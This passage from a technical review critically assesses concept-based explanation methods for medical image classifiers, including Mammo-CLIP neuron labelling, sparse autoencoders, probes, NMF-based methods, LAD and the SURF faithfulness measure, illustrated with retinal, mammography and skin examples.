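One example is neuron 451 in the last layer of Mammo-CLIP's image encoder. The sample set for this neuron had 84 images, half of them with breast implants. Four of the five best-matching phrases mention implants, and four of the five most activating images show them. But five images drawn at random from this set would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time. The set was also so small that all 84 images entered the matching score, including those that activated the neuron least. One of the matching phrases, "peri-implant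 fluid", describes something mammograms cannot show.

The match for neuron 242 is more convincing. Its five best phrases all contain "calcification", a deposit of calcium in the breast, and the five images that activate it most all show several calcifications. A radiologist found that three phrases fitted the images: "benign calcification", "benign skin calcification" and "cluster calcification". "Secretory calcification" did not fit, and nobody can judge "stable calcification" from one examination, because it means the deposits have not changed over time. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the matching may depend more on the keyword than on the full phrase. The evidence therefore supports labelling the neuron "calcification", but not a particular type of calcification, which doctors need to know to distinguish harmless deposits from suspicious ones.

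The study also counted a phrase as "learned" by the encoder if its match with a neuron was at least as good as the layer's average. Of the 763 phrases, 298 met this threshold. They comprised 240 mammography phrases and 58 ordinary words, few of which describe anything a mammogram could show. The threshold is probably too low, since some neurons will always match some phrases better than average.

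To see how training for a diagnosis affects the names given to features, the researchers added a classification layer to the encoder and fine-tuned separate classifiers for masses, suspicious calcifications, breast density and the BI-RADS cancer category. The mass classifier matched about as many mass phrases as the encoder did before fine-tuning, while the calcification classifier matched more calcification phrases. In its last layer, the calcification classifier gained mostly benign types, such as "eggshell calcification" and "skin calcification", but lost "amorphous calcification", which can be a sign of cancer.

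The classifier nevertheless recognised suspicious deposits well, with an AUROC of 0.975. Neurons that detect benign types might help it rule out suspicious ones by lowering the score, but a neuron's name does not show whether it raises or lowers the score. The density classifier matched slightly fewer density phrases after fine-tuning, although it had learned to grade density. A lower count therefore need not mean that the network encodes less information about a concept.

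### When a model names its own neurons

In the main experiment, Mammo-CLIP supplied the names for neurons in its own image encoder. Those neurons help to produce the encodings that Mammo-CLIP compares with the phrases, so a good match is not surprising. The study included several other combinations:

| Network whose neurons get names | Model that supplies the names | Sample images |
|---|---|---|
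| Encoder trained on ImageNet | The same encoder with a biomedical text encoder | Mammograms |
| Mammo-CLIP's image encoder | Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms |
| Classifiers fine-tuned from Mammo-CLIP | Mammo-CLIP | Mammograms |
| Encoder trained on ImageNet | CLIP | Everyday photographs |
| Mammo-CLIP's image encoder | CLIP | Everyday photographs |

Salahuddin and colleagues compared the first two rows and found that Mammo-CLIP's encoder matched more phrases, especially mammography phrases. They conclude that training on mammograms helps a network learn clinically relevant concepts. That may be true, but the comparison changes the naming model as well as the network. The paper describes the ImageNet version as an image encoder and a text encoder trained on separate data, and does not mention training them to match. If they were not trained to match, the similarity scores were close to arbitrary,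 and the poor names are not evidence about the network's neurons.

The last two rows show the opposite result. When CLIP supplied the names and the sample images were everyday photographs, the ImageNet encoder matched more phrases of both kinds than Mammo-CLIP's encoder did. This included mammography phrases, although none of the images was a mammogram. The number of matching phrases evidently depends heavily on the naming model and the sample images.

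The same problem affects a follow-up study of a ResNet101 classifier from a breast screening project. After reproducing the main results, the researchers found that this classifier's neurons matched the phrases less well than Mammo-CLIP's and had more names unrelated to mammography. They suggest that networks trained only on images may give doctors less interpretable explanations. But the difference may instead arise because Mammo-CLIP is worse at naming another network's neurons than its own. A fairer test would use a separately trained mammography VLM to name both networks' neurons on the same mammograms. The study also did not measure the ResNet101's diagnostic accuracy on the sample images, so it cannot show whether poorly matching names are associated with poor diagnoses.

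### Translating the whole list of activations

Neuron labelling can miss information that is spread across many neurons. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, translate the whole list of activations into CLIP's space instead. They pass the same images through a frozen encoder f and through CLIP's image encoder, then find the matrix W and the constants b that minimise the average of

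|W f(x) + b − CLIP(x)|²

The images need no labels. Once the map exists, a program can compare an image's translated activations with any phrase.

This works surprisingly well for everyday images. Moayeri and colleagues tested networks trained only on ImageNet, with about 25 million parameters each. On a few tasks, especially recognising colours, the translated activations outperformed the CLIP model whose text encoder supplied the phrases, although that model was over three times as large. On a dataset with annotated attributes, they detected the attributes with an AUROC of 0.8. A linear map is too simple to recognise much alone, so most of this information must come from the frozen encoder.

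However, the map can discard information the classifier uses. This version of CLIP produces 512 numbers for each image, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations. A linear map from 2,048 numbers to 512 leaves at least 1,536 independent directions in which the activations can change without changing the translation. If the map discards the direction that represents the dark camera border in the invented retinopathy classifier, no phrase can reveal that the classifier relies on the border.

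The map also doesn't depend on the head, so Text-To-Concept would describe two classifiers with the same encoder and different heads the same way, even though they could give a patient opposite diagnoses. It often describes whatever is most prominent in the image. In one example, a network classified a photograph as a cat and the explanation was "cushions".

The cushion example comes from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), which proposes an alternative called TEXTER. TEXTER isolates the features that contribute to a prediction before translating them. It first computes how much each feature adds to the class score, which for a linear head is the feature's weight multiplied by its activation. It then generates an artificial image that strongly activates the six features that contribute most. The classifier's encoder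 processes this image, a linear map translates the activations, and TEXTER returns the three closest phrases. For the cat, it gave "whisker spots".

The artificial images seem to preserve much of what the classifier responds to. A ResNet-50 put 92% of them in the same class as the original photograph. A vision transformer, a different type of network, did so for only 11%. That figure rose to 99% when the researchers first separated the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which is explained in the next part of this section.

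The evidence for the phrases is weaker. With a ResNet-50, the average CLIP similarity between the phrases and the artificial images was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for phrases chosen at random. But TEXTER generated those images and then chose its phrases to match them, so the comparison strongly favoured it.

TEXTER's candidate phrases would also cause problems in medicine. GPT-3.5 writes 100 descriptions of the predicted class, and Qwen2.5-VL adds 30 based on the image and the predicted class. For a prediction of diabetic retinopathy, most of these would describe signs of the disease. TEXTER could correctly isolate the camera border and still label it "exudate" because no candidate fitted better. Yamauchi and colleagues tested the method only on everyday images.

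Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, used a linear map to find a shortcut in chest X-ray classifiers. Their map runs in the other direction, from the VLM's space to the classifier's, so it turns a sentence into a concept direction v. The effect of moving along v on a class score is

S = w · v

where w holds the head's weights for the class. This is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, but it requires no example images. The researchers took 5,000 sentences from radiology reports and ranked them by their effect on each diagnosis.

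One study compared two ResNet-50 classifiers. The first was trained on the standard MIMIC-CXR training data. The second was trained on the same data without the patients who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, which made devices a shortcut for atelectasis. Of the 50 sentences with the largest effect on each classifier's atelectasis score, 44 mentioned devices for the biased classifier, compared with 13 for the standard one. The share of sentences about atelectasis itself was 4% for the biased classifier and 56% for the standard one.

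This is good evidence because the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew what the method should find. The method also does more than name features, because its calculation includes the head's weights. The 13 device sentences for the standard classifier are harder to interpret. That classifier may also rely somewhat on devices, but Nicolson and colleagues note that an inaccurate map or noise in the gradients could also produce irrelevant sentences.

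### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, in which case no single name fits it. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It converts the activations a into a longer list of features z, most of them zero for any given image, and then rebuilds the activations from z. In a common version, training minimises

|a − â|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|)

where â is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises lost information, and the second pushes features towards zero. Each feature has a decoder vector, which is the pattern it adds to the rebuilt activations when it is active.

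*MedConcept* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to Merlin, a vision-language model for abdominal CT scans, so its results describe Merlin's encoder, not a separate diagnostic classifier. Because Merlin has a text encoder, the method can automatically name each feature after the phrase closest to its decoder vector. The phrases came from UMLS, and ChatGPT added synonyms. A classifier trained only on images would need something like a linear map before this method could name its features.

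MedGemma checked the names by comparing each patient's most active concepts with the radiology report and marking them as aligned, unaligned or uncertain. For the top 25 concepts, the median share marked as aligned was about 30 to 35% in the Merlin Plus dataset. In AbdomenAtlas 3.0, it was below 10%, and more than 80% of the concepts were unaligned. These figures may understate the quality of the names, because a concept counts as unaligned when the report doesn't support it, and reports often omit normal or minor findings.

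Reports are a poor test of a feature's name because they describe the patient rather than the feature. If a feature that responds to the liver were named "ascites" (fluid in the abdomen), the name would still count as correct for every patient with ascites. Comparing the concepts with another patient's report would show how much of the agreement comes from phrases that fit many patients.

Some features describe the scan or the patient instead of a disease. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that features from BiomedParse, a medical image model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder, captured the type of scan, the imaging plane, anatomy and demographics. A vocabulary containing only diseases would give all these features the wrong names.

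*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tests how well a description of a feature predicts which images activate it. The study used DINOv3 and the tissue-slide encoder UNI2, which are general encoders that other systems can build on, not diagnostic classifiers. GPT-4.1 received images that activated a feature and images that did not, and described the difference. It then used the description to predict which of up to 200 new images would activate the feature. A good description should make these predictions accurate, whether or not it sounds medically plausible.

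The best F1 score for tissue slides was about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test seems to work when a concept is clear, since GPT-4.1's descriptions of facial attributes with known names scored 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the correct names. But GPT-4.1 both wrote and tested the descriptions, so a description could score well even if a pathologist would understand it differently.

The choice of images also affected the names. When GPT-4.1 saw only the slides that activated a feature most, the F1 score for tissue slides fell to 63.6%. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the strongest activations often come from unusual images. For example, a feature for hypochromasia, or pale staining, may respond most strongly to empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. CLIP-Dissect could have the same problem because it relies on the 100 images that activate a feature most.

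Adding similar slides that did not activate the feature gave an F1 score of at most 64.1%, compared with 68.4% for random slides. This appears to conflict with the results of Bouanani and colleagues, who got better names by contrasting similar images. The studies used different images, networks and measures, so both results may be right. In histopathology, two slides that differ only in the relevant feature may be hard to find.

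### Probes and co-occurring findings

With a probe, the researcher first chooses a name and then looks for activations that match it. The resulting direction always has that name, even though the probe may have learned something other than the named concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects in everyday photographs, using activations from a late layer of a ResNet-50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images.

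The researchers then trained a second probe for each object without showing it a single example of that object. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Run the ordinary horse probe on photographs without horses until it has wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse".
2. Train a new probe to distinguish these 50 photographs from other photographs without horses.
3. Test the new probe on photographs with and without horses.

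These probes reached an average accuracy of 74%, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the ordinary probes. For comparison, the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy may come from things that appear with the object, such as the grass around a horse.

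The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because the ordinary probe, which was trained on horses, selected the 50 photographs used to train the new one. Photographs that it misclassifies as horses have activations that point partly in its own direction, so the new probe will partly match the old one. A more direct test placed the objects in front of different backgrounds. The table shows accuracy in percent, with guessing at 50%. Some probes used activations averaged over all positions in the image, and some were trained on outlines of the objects.

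| Probe | Original background | Replaced background |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary, averaged over positions | 84.8 | 57.1 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Trained on outlines, averaged over positions | 72.8 | 60.7 |

The ordinary probes were hardly better than guessing once the background changed. They lost 28 points, while the probes trained on outlines lost only four. Artificial backgrounds may confuse the network in other ways, but that would not easily explain this difference. Training on outlines helped the probes rely more on the object, though even the best probe was right only about 61% of the time.

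The same error is easy to make with medical findings because one disease often causes several of them. Suppose a test set has 100 retinal photographs with exudates and 100 without. Haemorrhages appear in 90 of the photographs with exudates and 20 of those without. A probe that detects haemorrhages perfectly but ignores exudates would correctly label 90 of the photographs with exudates and 80 of those without, for an accuracy of 85%. A researcher who knew only the accuracy would probably conclude that the classifier encodes exudates.

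Both findings are on the retina, so replacing the background would not help. But the researcher could test the probe on the 30 photographs that show only one of the two findings, and the probe would get every one wrong. This test requires separate annotations for each finding. The concept labels that Mehta and colleagues assigned by disease would not be enough, because they never mark one finding without the other in diabetic retinopathy.

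A misnamed direction can also make tests of what the classifier uses misleading. If the "exudate" direction actually represents haemorrhages, a high TCAV score for "exudate" may show only that the classifier responds to haemorrhages. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that when a direction mixes a concept with things that accompany it, TCAV cannot show which of them affects the score.

Correctly naming a feature does not show that the diagnosis depends on it. In the invented retinopathy classifier, CLIP-Dissect could correctly name the exudate activation, and a probe could detect exudates from that activation even in photographs without haemorrhages. This would be good evidence that the classifier encodes exudates, but the diagnosis would still depend on the camera border.

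## Testing use by inserting and removing named concepts

Researchers can test whether a diagnosis depends on a concept by changing that concept in the classifier's activations and running the head again. Concept deletion removes the concept to test whether it is necessary for the diagnosis. Concept insertion sets every activation to zero and then adds the concept to test whether that concept alone is enough for the diagnosis. In July 2026, Akash and colleagues ran both tests on medical classifiers using Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a method that starts with named concepts and then searches for them in the activations.

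### Insertion and deletion scores

Both tests start from a ranking of the concepts by importance. A program deletes the top concept, then the top two, and so on until none remain, and records the classifier's accuracy at each step. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, define the deletion score for r concepts as

deletion = [(acc₀ − acc₁) + (acc₀ − acc₂) + … + (acc₀ − accᵣ)] / (r + 1)

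where acc₀ is the accuracy before any deletion. For insertion, the program adds the concepts in the same order, and the score is the average height of the accuracy curve. Higher is better for both.

In the invented example from earlier, the classifier reports retinopathy when its score is above 1. For one patient, the camera border adds 3 to the score and the exudate adds 0.2. Accuracy on this single image is 1 if the classifier reports retinopathy and 0 if it doesn't.

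| Ranking | Accuracy after 0, 1, 2 deletions | Deletion score | Accuracy after 0, 1, 2 insertions | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Exudate first | 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |

The correct ranking does better on both scores, but neither formula uses the concepts' names. If someone had mislabelled the border direction "exudate", as can happen with a misaligned probe, an explanation that ranked "exudate" first would still score 0.67 and 0.75.

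Neither score normally reaches 1. With 25 concepts, the usual number, the deletion score cannot exceed 25/26, or 0.962. The insertion score cannot exceed 0.98 if the classifier gets every image wrong when all activations are zero.

The number of classes also affects the deletion score. Once the program has deleted every concept, only the head's constants remain, so the classifier predicts the same class for every image. If it also predicts that class for its images at every earlier step, deletion never lowers accuracy on that class. Bhusal and colleagues found lower deletion scores on a four-class dataset of faces than on ImageNet (0.635 versus 0.891) and suggest that the classifier relies on fewer features there. But if deletion never lowers accuracy on one of the four classes, the highest possible average score is about 0.72, which could explain much of the difference.

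### Factorising activations without names

ICE, CRAFT and FACE, the methods that Akash and colleagues compared with LAD, all use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). A program collects the activations for images of one class in a table A, with a row for each image, crop or location and a column for each activation. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept direction, a pattern across all the activations. Each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one image, crop or location. U and W cannot contain negative numbers, so concepts can only add to each other. The program learns both tables by minimising the squared error, ½|A − UWᵀ|². It doesn't use words, so somebody has to name each concept by looking at the images with the most of it.

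Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They compared non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) with two other ways of simplifying activations and tested how well each preserved the classifier's output. Principal component analysis did best, with NMF close behind, but they preferred NMF because people found its concepts easier to interpret.

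*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorised the activations of image crops and changed how concepts are ranked. It multiplies the concept amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records the class score. It then ranks each concept by its total Sobol index, the share of the score's variance that remains when every other concept stays fixed. On more than 100,000 images, this ranking gave steeper insertion and deletion curves than ranking by TCAV. In one experiment, people tried to predict whether a classifier would call an image a husky or a wolf. By the last session, those who had seen CRAFT's explanations were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. The explanations didn't help with two species of fox, where the corresponding figures were 49.4% and 58.8%.

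A good reconstruction of the activations can still change the classifier's output. In the invented classifier, an error of 0.5 in the exudate activation changes the score by 0.05, but the same error in the border activation changes it by 1.5. Bhusal and colleagues found that for one class, "train", the classifier recognised only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions, although it had classified all the original images correctly. FACE therefore adds a penalty to the squared error:

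½|A − UWᵀ|² + λ × KL(original output, reconstructed output)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. λ sets the size of the penalty. On ten ImageNet classes, FACE scored 0.891 for deletion, ahead of CRAFT (0.752) and ICE (0.484).

It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from the penalty. An appendix table gives the same average divergence, 0.302, for every λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, although the paper uses 10⁻⁵ as an example of a helpful penalty. Larger values made the divergence worse. The starting values for U and W had a clear effect for the class "golf", where replacing random values with ones computed from the activations raised FACE's deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92.

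The three methods can also give different accounts of one classifier. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was the hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. A doctor using these methods on a retinal classifier would have to name the concepts and also choose between the methods' accounts.

### Fixing the names first

LAD replaces U with scores from a vision-language model, so each concept has a name from the start. For the fundus photographs, it works as follows:

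1. The language model GPT-4o-mini proposes 25 phrases for each disease, such as "bright exudate flecks". A program rejects generic phrases, near-duplicates and phrases that contain the disease's name.
2. A program makes 196 copies of each photograph and draws a small red circle on each, at a different point of a 14 × 14 grid. BiomedCLIP scores the similarity of every copy to every phrase.
3. These similarities form a table S, with a row for each location and a column for each phrase. LAD keeps S fixed.
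4. LAD learns only W, by minimising ½|A − SWᵀ|², where A holds the frozen classifier's activations at each location. Each column of W is the activation pattern that goes with one phrase.
5. To explain a new photograph, LAD keeps W fixed and estimates a new table, Ŝ, from the classifier's activations.

Suppose one location has a similarity of 0.3 to "bright exudate flecks" and 0.2 to "vascular dilation". LAD approximates the activations there as 0.3 times the first phrase's pattern plus 0.2 times the second's, and so on for all 25 phrases. With the similarities S fixed, this is much easier to solve than NMF because the optimization cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal.

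The last step does not use BiomedCLIP, so the map for "bright exudate flecks" shows where the classifier's activations contain that phrase's pattern, which may not be where BiomedCLIP would locate exudates. Akash and colleagues consider this a strength. They found that concept scores in 50 images were fairly even before fitting and more spread out afterwards. They conclude that the classifier's encoder determines which concepts remain, and that those concepts are causally aligned with the decision.

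The second conclusion doesn't follow from the fitting, because neither formula includes the head; only the insertion and deletion tests involve it. LAD favours patterns that help reconstruct the activations, but a classifier can encode such patterns without using them.

The percentages that LAD shows next to each concept have the same weakness. They measure the concept's share of the reconstruction:

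shareₖ = |Ŝₖ| |Wₖ| / (|Ŝ₁| |W₁| + … + |Ŝ₂₅| |W₂₅|)

In the invented classifier, the exudate activation is 2 and the border activation is 1, so this formula would give the exudate 67% and the border 33%. Their actual shares of the score are 6% and 94%. With a linear head, LAD could instead split the score as HU-MCD does, giving each concept s̄ₖ(w · Wₖ). Here w is the vector of the head's weights, and s̄ₖ is the concept's average amount across the image.

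### Results on retinas and skin

The fundus classifier, a DenseNet-121, sorted photographs into four diseases and "normal" with a balanced accuracy of 75.5%. The skin classifier, a ConvNeXt-Small, distinguished seven kinds of lesion in dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of the skin) with a balanced accuracy of 84.6%. The fundus scores are averages over the four diseases.

| Method | Fundus insertion | Fundus deletion | Dermoscopy insertion | Dermoscopy deletion |
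|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.980 | 0.418 |
| FACE | 0.980 | 0.863 | 0.790 | 0.254 |
| CRAFT | 0.980 | 0.850 | 0.940 | 0.366 |
| ICE | 0.980 | 0.455 | – | – |

The repeated 0.980 is the maximum insertion score under FACE's formula, which suggests that Akash and colleagues used the same definitions (Bhusal worked on both papers). If so, the deletion scores mean that the fundus classifier kept its diagnosis for an average of 0.2 of the 25 deletion steps with LAD's concepts, 2.3 with FACE's, 2.9 with CRAFT's and 12.9 with ICE's.

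Deleting LAD's top concept must therefore have changed the diagnosis in at least 80% of photographs, and inserting it alone restored the diagnosis in nearly all of them. These diseases usually have several signs, so it would be surprising if one sign, such as exudates, were both necessary and sufficient for the classifier's diagnosis.

The top concept may also be a pattern common to most photographs of the disease. BiomedCLIP encodes the whole photograph, so moving a small red circle may hardly change its scores. If each phrase has nearly the same score at every position, LAD can reproduce much of the activations by assigning the average activation pattern to one phrase. Deleting that phrase would remove most of the information the head uses, whether the average reflects exudates, the optic disc or a camera border.

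On ImageNet, raising the number of phrases from 10 to 100 reduced the reconstruction error by only 6%, from 1.477 to 1.382, as we would expect if the phrases had similar maps. A simple check would be to repeat the deletion test while keeping every concept that is active in nearly every image. *FaCT* (2025) did this for a few "always-on" concepts in the early layers of other networks.

Akash and colleagues also report that more phrases make LAD more faithful, but the maximum scores rise with the number of phrases.

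| Phrases per class | Insertion | Maximum | Deletion | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.909 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.962 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.990 |

As the number of phrases increased from 10 to 100, the deletion score rose by 0.096 and its maximum rose by 0.081, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the formula.

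Poor reconstructions also lower the maximum deletion score. On MobileNetV3-Large, a small network, LAD scored 0.946 for deletion and CRAFT scored 0.804. But CRAFT's reconstructions kept the original class for only 83.9% of images, which limits its deletion score to 0.807, so LAD's advantage on this network comes almost entirely from better reconstruction.

### Why the skin results are lower

On dermoscopy images, LAD still had the highest deletion score, but the classifier kept its diagnosis for about 14 of the 25 steps. Akash and colleagues attribute this to where the concepts appear, since deleting concepts at the lesion's border leaves the evidence inside it intact. For melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" fell on the edge of the lesion and the nearby skin, while dermatologists rely more on the pigment network and colours inside the lesion. The concepts covered the lesion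 itself mainly for basal cell carcinoma.

This can only be part of the explanation. FACE's formula rebuilds the activations from the remaining named concepts, so any evidence outside the 25 concepts is already gone. If the diagnosis stays the same, other named concepts must be enough to support it. A concept whose map lies on the border may also carry information from the interior, because activations in a late layer depend on a large part of the image. The low score suggests that many of LAD's concepts carry overlapping information.

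The paper also gives two grid sizes for this experiment, 7 × 7 in the text and 14 × 14 in two tables. The larger size is more plausible because a ConvNeXt-Small converts a 448-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of activations. Each point on a 7 × 7 grid would represent a square one seventh as wide as the image, which could be too coarse to separate a small lesion's border from its interior.

No clinician checked the concept names for either type of image. Akash and colleagues show a photograph of age-related macular degeneration in which the concept "drusen-like structures" marks yellow deposits, a typical sign of the disease. As with TEXTER, however, the phrases were written to suit the disease, so almost any pattern would get a plausible name.

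### Would nonsense names score as well?

The main evidence that the words matter comes from an experiment in which Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed table S with a learned one, which turns LAD into ordinary NMF. Across 500 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed the same, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language determines which concept directions LAD finds.

The result shows that fixing S changes the directions. But without any words, FACE scored 0.939 on the same classes and CRAFT scored 0.808, so high deletion scores don't require language. Starting values could also account for some of the 0.395 fall in LAD's ablation. They changed FACE's score for "golf" by 0.53, and the paper's description of the ablation doesn't mention them.

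More importantly, the experiment compares relevant phrases with no phrases, but it should compare them with irrelevant ones. BiomedCLIP would also produce a table of similarities for "wooden spoon" or for the signs of a different disease. If LAD's top concept is mostly an average pattern, those phrases might score just as well.

Akash and colleagues did not run this control, although it would be easy. Researchers could give the retinopathy images the 25 phrases for macular degeneration, or 25 random phrases, and fit W again. A large fall in the score from 0.954 would be good evidence that the meaning of the phrases matters. An unchanged score would provide no support for the names.

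The closest published control is for concept bottleneck models. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concept names in a bird classifier with phrases such as "bird pizza". In several examples, the model still identified the species correctly from one or two nonsense concepts. This happened because annotation tied each concept to particular classes, so a concept could reveal the class whatever its name meant. LAD doesn't train a classifier on such annotations, but it gives each class its own phrases and learns W from that class's images alone. Its patterns could therefore carry information about the class even if the phrases were meaningless.

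### Editing activations instead of images

Even when a concept is named correctly, deleting it changes the classifier's activations, not the photograph. If removing the "exudate" pattern reverses a diagnosis of retinopathy, the classifier might still report retinopathy in a photograph of the same eye without exudates, because the pattern could also include haemorrhages or blurred vessels. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) points out that methods of this kind intervene inside the model they explain, so the explanation and its test share parameters. Its own method regenerates the input instead.

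The edited activations may also be unlike those of any real photograph. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacement values that remove the most information from an image also push it furthest from the network's training data. An insertion test starts from such an unnatural input, so it gives the highest scores to whatever moves the input back toward the training data fastest.

This is less of a problem when deleting a pattern in the DenseNet-121 than when masking an image, which sends an altered picture through every layer. The network's head is linear, so deleting a pattern changes each class score by exactly that pattern's contribution. The change reliably measures how the head uses the pattern, but not what the pattern represents.

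Deleting a concept by rebuilding the activations from the remaining concepts also discards any information that the concepts never captured. To avoid this, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also tests removing concept directions from the original activations, leaving the rest intact. For LAD, this would show whether the classifier can still reach a diagnosis from evidence outside the 25 phrases. *FaCT* notes that deletion scores are comparable only between methods that use the same concepts from the same layer, because the scores also depend on the number of concepts and how importance is distributed among them. LAD and FACE use different concepts, so the gap between 0.954 and 0.863 does not measure faithfulness alone.

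LAD's results for a vision transformer show that the scores can be misleading when the edit doesn't change the activations the head uses. The network divides an image into patches and exchanges information among them, while a separate list of activations, the class token, collects the information the head uses. Akash and colleagues edited the patches but not the class token. On 500 ImageNet classes, LAD scored 0.98 for accuracy, 0.98 for insertion and 0.02 for deletion. The researchers warn that the deletion score is not comparable with those of other networks, because the class token still carries information from the original image.

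The same caveat applies to the insertion score. If the class token alone classified 98% of images correctly, accuracy would be 0.98 at every step, even with no concepts inserted. The insertion score would be 0.98 and the deletion score 0, almost exactly as reported. The high insertion score is therefore not evidence that the concepts are sufficient. The maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" covered the rock and water around a crocodile.

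### Testing the measures themselves

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may produce unrealistic activations. Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the activations alone and tests whether the explanation is enough to calculate the classifier's output. For each class, it computes

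predicted score = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ + b

where each p is the amount of a concept in the image, each α is the importance that the explanation gives it, and b is the head's constant. SURF then compares the prediction with the classifier's real output for every class. One measure is the average error in the scores. The other converts the scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences:

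probability error = ½(|q₁ − q̂₁| + |q₂ − q̂₂| + … )

Here q is the classifier's probability for a class and q̂ is the probability predicted from the explanation. If the classifier gives three diseases probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2. The error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

In the invented retinopathy classifier, an explanation with the right importances correctly predicts 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 3 = 3.2. An explanation that swaps them predicts 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.1 = 6.1. SURF would detect this error even if the classifier still reported retinopathy.

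Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two older measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. They started with a perfect explanation, which used the weights of the classifier's head as concept directions and importances. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally randomised the directions too. A sound measure should give a larger error after each change. The table shows the probability error for each measure.

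| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't use importances, so it didn't detect the first change. The measure from ConceptSHAP, another method for discovering concepts, gave the fully random explanation the best score. This measure trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations from the concepts, and that network may have learned to compensate for a bad explanation.

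SURF had to give the perfect explanation an error of zero, because its formula has the same form as the linear head. Its results for explanations with random importances are more informative. The predictions still had the right top class for 97.5% of images, even though the probabilities were badly wrong. Insertion and deletion scores measure only whether the top class is right, so they could miss such errors.

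The experiment did not include deletion scores. This version of the test could not have assessed them fairly, because each class had only one concept, so random importances could not change its rank. With several concepts, the deletion score does depend on their ranking, as the CRAFT results show, but it does not depend on the size of the importances. In the invented classifier, an explanation that gave the border an importance of 300 instead of 3 would have the same deletion score.

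Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The top-class column shows how often the explanation predicted the same class as the classifier.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
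| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CRAFT usually predicted the right class, but its probability error was almost as large as the fully random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful. Even the best of them, the sparse autoencoder, assigned about a fifth of the total probability to the wrong classes. Results also varied by network. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports a lowest error of 0.567 on the VGG11 network.

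SURF is a harsh test for some of these methods. CRAFT normally uses 25 concepts, and its importances are shares of variance, which were not designed to be multiplied by each concept's amount and added up to a class score. ICE and CRAFT also learn each class's concepts from that class's images, whereas SURF applies them to images of every class. A doctor who only wants to know which features support "retinopathy" may not need an explanation that reproduces the scores for four other diagnoses. But Kumar and Ahuja make the good point that a user who sees concepts with importances will try to work out how they lead to the output. If the output doesn't follow from them, the explanation is misleading even when its top concept is correct.

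The choice of measure can also change which method looks better. The HU-MCD paper used deletion in images to show that its method was more faithful than the older MCD. On SURF, HU-MCD also did better when both methods had a few concepts per class, but MCD did better when both had more.

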